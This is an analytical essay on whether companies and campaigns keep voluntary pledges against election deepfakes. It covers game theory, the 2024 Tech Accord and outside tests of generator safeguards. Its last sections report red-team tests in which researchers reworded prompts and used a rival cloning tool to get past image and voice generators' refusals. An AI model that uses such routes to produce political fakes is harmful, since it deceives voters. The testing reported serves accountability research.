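# When Political Campaigns and Platforms Keep Voluntary AI Pledges Under Competitive Pressure

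## What a voluntary pledge is, and why a close race strains it

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires and no court enforces. Since 2023, technology companies, online platforms and political parties have made a number of such promises about artificial intelligence in elections. Most concern deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. In January 2024, somebody used robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Shortly before an election in Slovakia, a liberal candidate was heard in faked recordings planning to rig the vote and raise the price of beer (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*).

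Most voluntary AI pledges carry no penalty for the companies, parties and candidates that break them. Those who sign are usually competing with each other or with somebody who never signed, which raises the question of why they would keep the promise once breaking it would help them.

### Two promises and two races

Some signatories promise not to make or use deceptive AI content. These include parties, candidates, and companies whose image and voice generators could produce it. Other signatories promise to detect, label or remove deceptive content made by others, as twenty technology companies did in a February 2024 accord.

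Outsiders can check a promise not to use deepfakes more easily than a promise to detect them. A campaign that broadcasts a deepfake under its own name breaks its promise in public, though an anonymous leak is harder to trace. When a platform misses a deepfake, there is no similar public evidence, and a count of the fakes it removed does not show how many stayed up. Often the public has only a self-report, which is the signatory's own unverified account of what it did.

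Labelling takes several forms that are easy to confuse. A disclaimer is a notice inside an ad, where the sponsor tells viewers that it used AI. A platform label is a notice the platform adds beside the content because the advertiser declared AI use or the platform detected it. Platform labels can be very discreet. In CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, New York University researchers describe searching the political ads in Meta's and Google's archives by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the data they exported left out the labels and they could not search by keyword. A provenance signal is a watermark or signed metadata that records how a file was made. It is supposed to travel with the file, but much political content circulates as short social media posts with neither watermark nor metadata, according to *Measuring Generative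 AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026).

The signatories also face different kinds of competition. Campaigns compete for one seat on a fixed date, and the loser cannot win the votes back afterward. Companies compete for users, advertisers and a technical lead, with no fixed end date and room for more than one winner. The leading AI developers, which have made their own safety promises, also compete this way.

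Campaigns also face a complication that companies mostly do not, because a candidate's pledge does not bind outside groups. These are organisations, such as US super PACs, that campaign for or against a candidate but that no candidate runs. If an outside group airs a fake, the candidate benefits and has still technically kept the promise.

### When a pledge counts as kept

To say that a signatory kept its pledge could mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before:

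1. The signatory did what it had promised.
2. It would not have done so anyway.
3. It did so when this cost it something against a rival.

A party that never wanted to use AI fakes, perhaps because its leaders find them distasteful or nobody on the staff knows how to make one, may still sign a pledge against them. If it then uses none during the election, it has kept its promise. But it would have done the same without signing, so its conduct is no evidence that the pledge worked.

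Restraint of this kind exists. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* includes a survey of American political consultants in which only 20% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it, though they may act differently in the last week before an election. Behaviour also varies without pledges. Gueorguieva and her co-authors ran AI detectors over the websites, emails and X posts of US candidates from 2023 to 2025, and found that incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less AI content than challengers' did. The finding covers all detectable AI content, most of it presumably harmless, but it means that an incumbent who signs a pledge and then abstains should be compared with other incumbents, who were already using less AI.

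The general version of this problem comes from the study of treaties. Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with their agreements, with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they promised what they were going to do anyway. They compare this to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at orchestra concerts in two districts, finds equally few in both, and decides that cutting rehearsals did no harm. She has not noticed that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces.

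On this view, one needs to know an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody observes that directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, either conditions when the parties signed or a projection of the trend up to that point. For AI in campaigns, the projection looks like the better choice because detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025. A party that held its use steady after signing may have given up quite a lot.

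The scholars they criticised argue that most breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and few from a deliberate decision to cheat. The point also applies to platforms. A platform that misses a deepfake may simply not have a detector good enough to catch it, and a fine would not supply one. The cause of a breach affects what the remedy should be, but the platform has still broken its promise.

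Keeping a pledge is a sacrifice only if breaking it would have given the signatory an advantage over a rival. A pledge might stop a campaign from using fakes that it would otherwise have used out of habit, but that would have won it no votes. The pledge then changed what the campaign did, but we can't tell from this whether the campaign would keep it under pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose two campaigns have both promised not to use deepfakes. The table shows one campaign's result for each combination of choices, and the rival's results are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative.

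| | Rival abstains | Rival uses fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign abstains | 0 | −3 |
| Campaign uses fakes | +3 | −1 |

If the rival abstains, a campaign gets +3 by using fakes and 0 by abstaining. If the rival uses fakes, the campaign gets −1 by using them too and −3 by abstaining. Using fakes is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both campaigns can work this out, so both use fakes and get −1, when they would have got 0 if both had abstained. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

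The −1 stands for damage that both sides share, such as voters trusting nothing they see. It may be the most realistic number in the table. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes were more likely to erode trust in elections and media broadly than to change opinions of any single candidate. That would make +3 too high, but a campaign acts on what it believes a fake will do for it.

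Signing a pledge changes none of these numbers. A penalty does. Suppose a campaign that uses fakes suffers a loss L with probability p, so that its expected loss is pL. Breaking first then yields 3 − pL instead of 3, and the gain disappears once pL is at least 3. A breach that goes unpunished nine times out of ten needs a penalty of 30. (Answering a rival's fakes in kind gains only 2, the difference between −3 and −1, so a penalty big enough to deter the first breach deters the reply as well.)

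In practice, p, the chance that a broken pledge is penalized, is likely to be the weak part. Twenty-six US states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure, and Gueorguieva and her co-authors note a lack of litigation under them. If legal penalties are rarely imposed, penalties for breaking a publicly announced voluntary pledge are probably even rarer.

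Repetition can take the place of a penalty. Say the same two campaigns meet in election after election, and each will abstain for as long as the other does, but will use fakes for ever after a single breach. Game theorists call this strategy "Grim". Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a campaign gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the pledge yields 0 in every round. Breaking it yields +3 now and then −1 in every later round, and those losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, or δ/(1 − δ). The pledge holds only if that sum is at least 3:

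δ ≥ (3 − 0)/(3 + 1) = 0.75

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the general formula as g/(1 + g). Here g is the extra gain from breaking first, with payoffs scaled so that mutual restraint is worth 1 more than mutual defection. In this example, g is 3. The weight can reflect impatience or the chance of another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way.

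The formula assumes that the rival notices every breach. If it notices only half of them, the expected retaliation also halves, and the required weight rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. Anonymous fakes are therefore a problem for the pledge even when the parties are patient. Bigger promises are also harder to enforce. In a tariff model used by Downs and colleagues, two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even endless retaliation cannot enforce a cut deeper than about 37%.

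A one-time candidate fails the condition outright. With no next round δ is zero, and there is nothing for the rival to retaliate against. Two or three more contests do not help if everyone knows which will be the last. In the last one both sides will use fakes whatever happened before, so nothing is left to protect in the one before that, and the reasoning runs back to the start. (Real people do cooperate in long games with a known end, until the last few rounds.)

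A party may narrowly meet the condition, because it expects to be on the ballot long after any given candidate has retired. If it discounts the future by 5% a year and faces the same rival every four years, it gives the next election a weight of about 0.81. A one-in-ten chance that one of the two will no longer be a serious contender by then lowers that weight to 0.73, just under the threshold.

The party also has to get its candidate to act as if the party's future were the candidate's own. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) analyses a version of this problem for policy promises. In the model, a politician in the last term of a career has no reason to honour the platform, and voters know it. The party's next candidate does want the promise kept, and can compensate the outgoing politician for keeping it. This works only while each generation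 expects the next to compensate it in turn. For a deepfake pledge, the compensation might be an appointment, an endorsement or campaign money that the party can withhold. A candidate who needs none of these has no more reason to keep the pledge than one who runs only once.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory experiments from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. About 49% of participants cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game when δ was high enough for cooperation to be sustainable, compared with about 14% when it was too low. One reason so many defected even when δ was high enough is that they could not be sure the other player would cooperate. Suppose a rival is equally likely to play Grim or to defect throughout. The campaigns in the example would then need a weight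 of 5/6, or about 0.83, for cooperation to be the better bet, slightly more than the party's 0.81.

This assumes that a fake helps the campaign that uses it. Suppose instead that voters punish fakes so heavily that a campaign using them alone gets −2 rather than +3. If the target still gets −3, there are two stable outcomes, both campaigns abstaining or both using fakes, because each does best to match its rival. A pledge could then prevent fakes just by assuring each campaign that the other will abstain. If the backlash also spares the target its loss, abstaining is better whatever the rival does. Both campaigns then keep the pledge, but it makes no difference because they would have abstained anyway.

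It is unclear whether voters punish fakes. In surveys for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) told American partisans and independents about deceptive AI use by one of the two main parties. Respondents saw this as a violation of norms, but the party responsible lost no significant favourability among its supporters or its opponents. Support for stricter AI regulation did rise, which is a consequence a campaign can tolerate.

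An experiment at New York University suggests the opposite. The researchers showed participants ads for invented candidates in invented county races, with AI disclaimers of the kind that state laws require, as the lead researcher explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers reacted badly to candidates whose ads carried the disclaimers. This result may differ partly because people have no loyalty to invented candidates.

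The larger difference, I would argue on the evidence, lies in what the participants were reacting to.

The New York participants saw a disclaimer, which only a campaign that discloses its AI use would carry. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reported on a study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which a disclaimer made viewers more mistrustful even when the ad contained no AI content. Voters may thus penalise a campaign for keeping its promise to add disclaimers, while a rival that hides its AI use keeps the +3.

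### Why closeness matters

The table gives +3 the same value in every race. In a real election, a campaign wants to win the seat, so a few points of margin matter much more in some races than in others.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a fake shifts the margin by 3 percentage points and that the final result differs from the polls by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A candidate's chance of winning is then the probability that the error does not erase the lead.

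| Standing in the polls | Chance of winning | Chance after a 3-point shift | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 77% | 27 |
| 4 points behind | 16% | 40% | 24 |
| 8 points behind | 2.3% | 10.6% | 8 |
| 12 points behind | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1 |

The same fake is worth about 25 times as much to the tied candidate as to the one who trails by 12 points. If one breach in ten leads to punishment, the penalty must be nearly three times as bad as losing the seat to deter the tied candidate, but only about a ninth as bad to deter the one who trails. A pledge kept through a string of safe seats has therefore not been tested much.

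A standard deviation of 4 points for polling error is reasonable, though a little low. It implies an average miss of about 3.2 points. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found an average miss on the margin of 3.3 points in 2024, but 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports an average of 5.9 points since 1998 for individual polls in the last three weeks of a race, primaries included. Larger errors narrow the difference between what the tied and trailing candidates gain from the fake, but don't remove it. With a standard deviation of 6, the fake adds 19 percentage points to the tied candidate's chance of winning and about 4 to that of the candidate who trails by 12.

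Campaigns also have to decide whether to keep a pledge before they know how close the race is. In the 2026 midterms, the final polling average had the Democrats ahead by 8.9 points in the national House vote, while early projections put their actual lead at roughly 13, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026). The Democrats also won all six Senate races that forecasters had rated toss-ups. In those races, the average misses of five national pollsters ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). Some of those campaigns may have spent October wrongly believing they were tied, and they would have been just as tempted to break a pledge as if the race had been that close.

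## The 2024 tech accord on deceptive election AI

Twenty companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a pledge, on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of heads of state and of military and intelligence officials. They had started work on it at the beginning of the year and agreed on the text within six weeks, according to WYSU's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

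The 20 original signatories included developers of AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI), the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and large platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. O'Brien and Swenson called X one of the biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams after buying it. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign. The first list in Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* and the 27 names on the Munich Security Conference's page suggest that seven more organisations joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. None of the seven runs a large social network or a well-known image generator. The count of 27 slightly overstates the number of independent signatories, because it includes Microsoft and two companies it owns, GitHub and LinkedIn.

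### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) addresses "Deceptive AI Election Content", which it defines as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders", or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

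The accord's definition of deceptive content leaves out much that could mislead a voter. It does not cover written text, such as a chatbot's answer that gives someone the wrong registration deadline. It also excludes fakes made with ordinary editing software, although the signatories acknowledged that these "cheapfakes" can serve the same purpose as AI fakes. A realistic AI picture of anonymous people stuffing a ballot box is probably excluded too, unless those people count as key stakeholders.

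The companies also narrowed the list of products the accord covered. They included large public platforms and open models but left out research models, demos and tools meant mainly for business customers. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, unveiled the day before the signing, was exempt as a research preview, at least at first.

After the definition, the accord lists seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, "responsive protection", evaluation, public awareness and resilience. It then lists eight commitments, which the companies undertook to follow "through 2024". The commitments are weaker than the goals in a couple of places. One goal is to provide "swift and proportionate responses" to deceptive content, but in the matching commitment the companies are "seeking to appropriately address" it, with no mention of speed. Another goal is to evaluate the results of the year's efforts together,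 and no commitment really corresponds to it.

### Which promises a company could have broken

Whether a company could break one of the eight commitments depends mostly on the verbs.

| Commitment | Key wording | What would break it | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology such as watermarks and detectors | "supporting", "continuing to invest", "working toward" | Doing no such work | Partly, from products |
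| 2. Assess models for election risks | "assessing" | Running no assessment | No, since results can stay private |
| 3. Detect deceptive content on platforms | "seeking to detect" | Not looking | Hardly |
| 4. Respond to detected content | "seeking to appropriately address" | Ignoring known fakes | Sometimes |
| 5. Share methods and signals with other companies | "sharing best practices", "exploring pathways" | Sharing nothing | Only the other companies |
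| 6. Tell the public what the company does | "providing transparency" | Publishing nothing | Yes |
| 7. Talk to civil society and academics | "continuing to engage" | Breaking off contact | The people concerned could |
| 8. Support public awareness | "supporting efforts" | Supporting none | Mostly |

A company that commits to "seeking to detect" fakes keeps its word even if it looks for them and misses every one. The fourth commitment covers only the deceptive content that "we detect", so a platform with a poor detector has less to deal with than a platform with a good one. Platforms can also deal with a fake without taking it down. The examples in the text are publishing policies and adding context, and platforms are to take particular care with satire and political expression.

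The phrase "working toward" is even looser, because a developer could spend all of 2024 working toward attaching machine-readable marks to its images, attach none, and still comply with the accord.

The second commitment has the firmest verb of the eight, but the companies did not promise to publish their assessments. The sixth is therefore the only commitment that an outsider could confidently have found broken, and a company could keep it by posting its policy online.

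The accord did not require signatories to remove deepfakes, report progress or admit auditors. It set no penalty for a breach, not even expulsion. In the terms of the campaign example, the expected loss pL from a breach came only from bad publicity.

### What the vague terms bought

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose wording to O'Brien and Swenson. He said each company had its own content policies and nobody was trying to put them all in a "straitjacket". The two reporters thought the vagueness had probably helped win over such a varied group. WYSU reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered the show of unity an accomplishment in itself.

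This is a good argument where having many members achieves something, as it does for provenance signals. These signals are useless unless the company that made the generator attaches them and the platform reads them, so OpenAI gains little by marking images, and Meta gains little by building a reader, if the other side does nothing. A pledge can help here even without penalties, by assuring each company that the others will do their part.

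By September 2024 companies had made some progress of this kind, much of it using a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), OpenAI reported that it was attaching C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3, and Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn reported that they had begun to read such metadata and label content accordingly.

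A company that takes down a popular fake or turns away a paying political customer bears the loss alone, and a less scrupulous rival may pick up the business. Getting companies to commit to this would have required firm terms, which X might well have refused to sign. X did sign the accord, but by the argument Downs and colleagues make about treaties, even perfect compliance with such a shallow agreement would be weak evidence of restraint.

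### What the companies reported

The accord did not require signatories to report, so outsiders asked them for information. In CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), published three months after the signing, Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked what exactly the companies were doing and how well it worked. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, and the scholar David Evan Harris had called for monthly public reports to show that such agreements were more than "PR window-dressing". Dave Leichtman of Microsoft answered that the proof would come after the election, when the companies could look back and say they had done a good job, and he hoped the Brennan Center would agree.

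Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had supported the accord in Munich. On 14 May 2024 he wrote to the 26 companies that had signed by then, with nine questions and a deadline ten days later, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). In August he published 20 replies and named four companies that had sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. (The remaining two, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft, which did reply.)

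Senator Mark Warner concluded in his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) that the companies had clear policies but were worryingly unspecific about how they enforced them. He was also "deeply concerned" that they had no robust, standardised way to share information about fakes. That complaint counts against the defence of vague terms, because information sharing was the main benefit a long list of members could have brought.

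The replies varied widely. Isakowitz (2024), writing for Google, sent ten pages. He listed the products whose images carried Google's SynthID watermark and described YouTube's rule that creators must disclose realistic synthetic content, with a more prominent label on videos about elections. He also gave figures for public education, such as €25 million to help launch the European Media & Information Fund, which had since paid for 70 projects in 24 countries. Some of the biggest numbers were old, such as the more than four billion times Google's election information panels had appeared in 2020.

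Fernández (2024), writing for X, devoted most of his letter to Community Notes, the system through which users write corrections to other people's posts. He reported that contributors had written about 3,500 notes on images and videos, and that these notes appeared on over 331,000 posts. Such a note could help with an election deepfake, but contributors were using them on anything misleading, including video game footage that people passed off as real.

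He offered much less on AI content itself. X was "working on product features" to let users label AI content and "exploring product interventions" to detect it. So X had neither in place nearly four months after signing and five months before the US election. This is hard to call a breach, because a company that is exploring ways to detect AI content can plausibly claim to be seeking to detect it.

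Signatories had another opportunity to report in September 2024, on the accord's own website. Fourteen posted updates, counting GitHub and LinkedIn separately, but X did not. Some updates had little to do with the accord. LG AI Research reported on ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG Group employees that cites sources for its answers. The accord excludes business tools like this one and covers only audio, video and images.

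### The Brennan Center's assessment

The most systematic outside review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It draws on three sources: the replies to Warner, the September updates, and answers to a request the Center sent to all 27 signatories in December 2024. For each source, it rated companies on each of the eight commitments as having met it by their own report, partly met it by their own report, or reported nothing or made no progress. It left out commitments that could not apply to a company, such as content policies for the chip designer Arm. The overall score used each company's best rating from the three sources.

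For the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), researchers assumed good faith, did not check the companies' claims against outside information, and applied a gentler standard wherever the accord's wording was non-binding.

Even so, the results were poor:

- 85% of companies gave Warner some information.
- Only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center.
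- The reports covered 66.4% of the commitments on average, or a little over five of the eight.
- Six companies used all three opportunities: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The drop from 85% to 44% could be due to who wrote or when they wrote, and there is no way to separate the two. Warner chaired a Senate committee and wrote before the election. The Brennan Center had no official power and wrote six weeks after the election, with a January deadline that fell after the accord had expired.

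Some of the answers the Brennan Center did get had little substance. In the correspondence that the Brennan Center (2025) published, Google replied about the accord that the researchers already seemed to have its latest update, and included a link to the September page. Amazon wrote about data encryption, a certification for how it manages AI risk, and its new Nova models and their watermarks, but did not mention elections.

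The ratings measure reporting, though, so they are not a record of conduct. Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5% of the lowest ratings. A company that did good work but did not report it would score worse than one that did little and described it well. Google's rating for public education also varied with how it described its work. It got "partially met" for one general sentence in its September update, and "met" for a more detailed letter to Warner sent three months earlier.

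(There is also a slip in the main report. It praises Google for a €25 million contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund. Isakowitz wrote that Google supported that fund, but the €25 million went to the European Media & Information Fund.)

Nobody else has much better evidence of whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the outcome of a major election in 2024. It is hard to tell whether the accord deserves any credit for that, because there was no comparable election year without an accord and the companies had not agreed beforehand on how to measure success. Leichtman's test was to look back and see whether they had done a good job, which each company could judge for itself.

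### What was already under way

Many of the measures in the September updates would probably have happened without the accord, because the companies had started on them before February 2024:

- Google began to require disclosure of synthetic content in election ads in 2023.
- Meta put a similar rule into force in January 2024, and had labelled images from its own generator since 2023.
- TikTok had required creators to label realistic AI content, and banned fake endorsements by public officials, since 2023.
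- OpenAI announced a set of election policies in January 2024.

Measures that began after the signing did not necessarily result from the accord. Meta started to label images from other companies' generators in May 2024, three months after signing, but WYSU reported on the day of the signing that Meta had announced this plan the week before. YouTube's disclosure rule for creators took effect in mid-March, but WYSU's report already referred to it as existing policy. In the accord itself, the companies openly promised to "continue to build upon" their earlier efforts, and two of the steps they listed, investing in provenance technology and talking to civil society, begin with "continuing".

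A few measures look newer. GitHub rewrote its acceptable use policy in April 2024 to cover tools for making disinformation, and linked the change to the accord. Anthropic tightened its election rules in May. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education, and Microsoft opened a portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. The accord may have caused or sped up some of these measures.

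Contributions that put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals are harder to find. Two million dollars is very little to Microsoft. McAfee contributed a deepfake detector, which it launched as a product in August 2024.

The best candidate for a real sacrifice is OpenAI's delay in releasing Sora, which the accord did not require. OpenAI limited Sora to a group of testers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2024 that he did not expect to release it "before an election this year", CyberScoop reported. Holding back a finished product for months could be such a sacrifice, but Google was also limiting its video generator, Veo, to selected creators, so neither company was losing many customers to the other. They may also have had other reasons to wait, such as the expense of running the models or how ready they were.

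### After 2024

The commitments ran out at the end of the year. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) noted in February 2025 that the term was ending and called for longer-lasting commitments, with concrete benchmarks and steady funding for the staff who carry them out. That month, the Munich Security Conference and a partner foundation brought 25 people from companies, government, academia and civil society to a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI in elections. The conference reports the meeting but does not report a renewal of the commitments.

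Later appeals also suggest that the accord has lapsed, although nobody announced its end and no joint pledge replaced it. When Warner (2026) wrote to companies again in March 2026, he still called the accord by its 2024 title, described it as imperfect, and requested new public commitments for the midterms. This time the 17 recipients included several that had never signed, such as Midjourney and Reddit, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* (2026). In June, 24 American advocacy groups urged companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). The groups probably would not have needed to ask companies to re-commit if the promises were still in force.

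Instead, companies made separate statements. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared those that had appeared by 10 June:

| Company | Announced for the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voting information and results from outside partners, SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata, a tool for checking images, no political ads |
| Anthropic | Links to official voting information, tests for misuse and political bias |
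| Google | Watermarks on AI output, a tool that helps politicians find fakes of themselves on YouTube |
| Meta | Labels on AI content in ads and posts, but nothing about safeguards on its own AI models |
| Microsoft | Nothing new |

Some of this repeated earlier announcements. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* noted that OpenAI had announced its use of SynthID a week earlier. Anthropic offers no model that generates images, audio or video, so the accord's definition would have covered few of its products even if the companies had renewed the agreement.

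Meanwhile, the politics had changed. In their June letter, the advocacy groups complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half and replaced fact-checkers with users' notes. Bernard describes AI companies under attack from the right for alleged bias against conservatives, and recalls that Donald Trump had threatened to jail Mark Zuckerberg over a politically neutral 2020 donation for election infrastructure. For an American platform in 2026, pressure from the government may have been a bigger reason than competition to keep election promises modest.

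In October, senior Democratic lawmakers warned tech firms of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). The same month, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026) reported that Brennan Center tests had found significant flaws in the safeguards of popular chatbots. Some efforts continued, however. On election day, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton 2026) described how the leading AI developers had revived the election war room, an old practice of the social media companies.

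Because the companies share no common text, each can also revise its promises alone. In its September 2024 update, OpenAI reported that it prohibited using its tools for political campaigning. Its 2026 statement ruled out "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, which Bernard reads as openness to other uses by campaigns. OpenAI's formal policy still banned all campaigning, so a campaign manager who read both documents could not have been sure which one the company meant to keep.

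## Limits on faking candidates in image and voice generators

The accord left each company to write its own rules on faking candidates. Outsiders can test a company's rules for an image or voice generator by prompting the tool and checking its output. Several groups did this in 2024, so there is better evidence about these promises than about most of the accord's commitments.

### What the toolmakers promised

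In January 2024, a month before the accord, OpenAI (2024) said that its image generator, DALL·E, declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. The company also barred customers from building applications for political campaigning, chatbots that pose as candidates, or anything that misleads people about how to vote. Midjourney prohibited images made for political campaigns or to influence an election, but not pictures of politicians as such. ElevenLabs prohibited harmful impersonation, but allowed voice clones of public figures if listeners would clearly recognise them as parody.

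A company can enforce such rules at several points. It can refuse a request or rewrite it to remove any names, and it can check the image before the user sees it. It can also attach a provenance signal, such as a watermark, to the file, or trace a fake to the account that made it and suspend the user. The later steps protect voters less, because a watermark helps only if somebody looks for it, and a fake may have reached its audience by the time the company suspends the account.

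### The New Hampshire robocall

ElevenLabs got no further than the last step in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received the robocall in President Biden's voice. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the caller told Democrats their votes made a difference "in November, not this Tuesday". GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott’s AI voice speaking* attributes the fake to a political ally of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination.

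At first nobody knew whose software had generated the voice on the phone call. Bloomberg ran a recording through ElevenLabs' public detector, which put the likelihood of a match at 2% (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The detector works reliably only on the original file, and nobody had more than a recording of the call.

Researchers at Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the recording, cut it into 155 quarter-second segments and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Pindrop's chief executive named ElevenLabs as the likely source in Balasubramaniyan (2024), *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*. When Bloomberg ran the cleaned recording through ElevenLabs' detector, the result rose to 84%. ElevenLabs traced the fake to its creator and suspended the account.

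ElevenLabs had a lot to lose from the publicity. That same week it announced $80 million in new investment at a valuation of $1.1 billion, and only five of its 40 employees worked on content moderation, according to Murphy and colleagues.

In February 2024 ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", a filter meant to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and Britain. In April its rules still allowed satirical impersonation of candidates, and political advertising with the company's written approval. By the time ElevenLabs published *An update on our preparation for elections*, before the November vote, the rules prohibited all campaigning and all imitation of candidates' voices, and the filter covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities.

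ElevenLabs also signed the accord in February, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the accord or the robocall led to the filter. I think it was mainly the robocall, because the filter blocks the kind of fake that had just embarrassed the company, and the accord did not require a filter.

### Tests of voice generators

The first good test of the filter came in May 2024 from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), its researchers tried to make each of six popular tools produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, for 40 trials per tool. They counted a trial as a failure when at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. The tools failed 193 of the 240 trials, or 80%.

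| Tool | Written rule on election content | Convincing fakes | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Yes | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | No | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | No | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |

All 25 blocked recordings came from ElevenLabs. Five of the eight politicians were American or British, and five politicians times five statements is 25, so the filter stopped every attempt to fake politicians from the two countries ElevenLabs had named in its announcement. For the three politicians from the European Union, whose parliamentary elections were a month away, 14 of 15 attempts with ElevenLabs produced a convincing fake.

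Written rules alone made hardly any difference. Speechify prohibited cloning people without their consent and PlayHT had no relevant rules, yet both failed every trial. Veed explicitly prohibited election content, but its better score came from clips that sounded wrong.

Three of the tools required users to supply a recording of a set statement before they could clone a voice. The researchers got past this check by using another company's cloning tool. A careless competitor can therefore weaken a careful company's safeguards as well as take its customers. ElevenLabs told NPR that it hoped its competitors would adopt similar features (*It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards*, 2024).

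### Tests of image generators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) had run a similar test on images in March. It gave each of four tools 40 prompts about the US election, 160 trials in all, and reworded a prompt when the plain version did not work. Safeguards failed in 41% of trials overall: 65% for Midjourney, 38% for Microsoft's Image Creator, 35% for Stability AI's DreamStudio and 28% for ChatGPT Plus, which uses DALL·E.

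These averages combine two kinds of picture with very different failure rates. When researchers asked for compromising images of Biden or Trump, ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every attempt, while Midjourney failed to block them in 65% of trials and DreamStudio in 30% (calculated from its other scores). For scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation, ChatGPT Plus failed in 55% of trials and Image Creator in 75%. The companies behind these two tools had evidently focused on recognisable politicians, although OpenAI's rules also covered ballot boxes.

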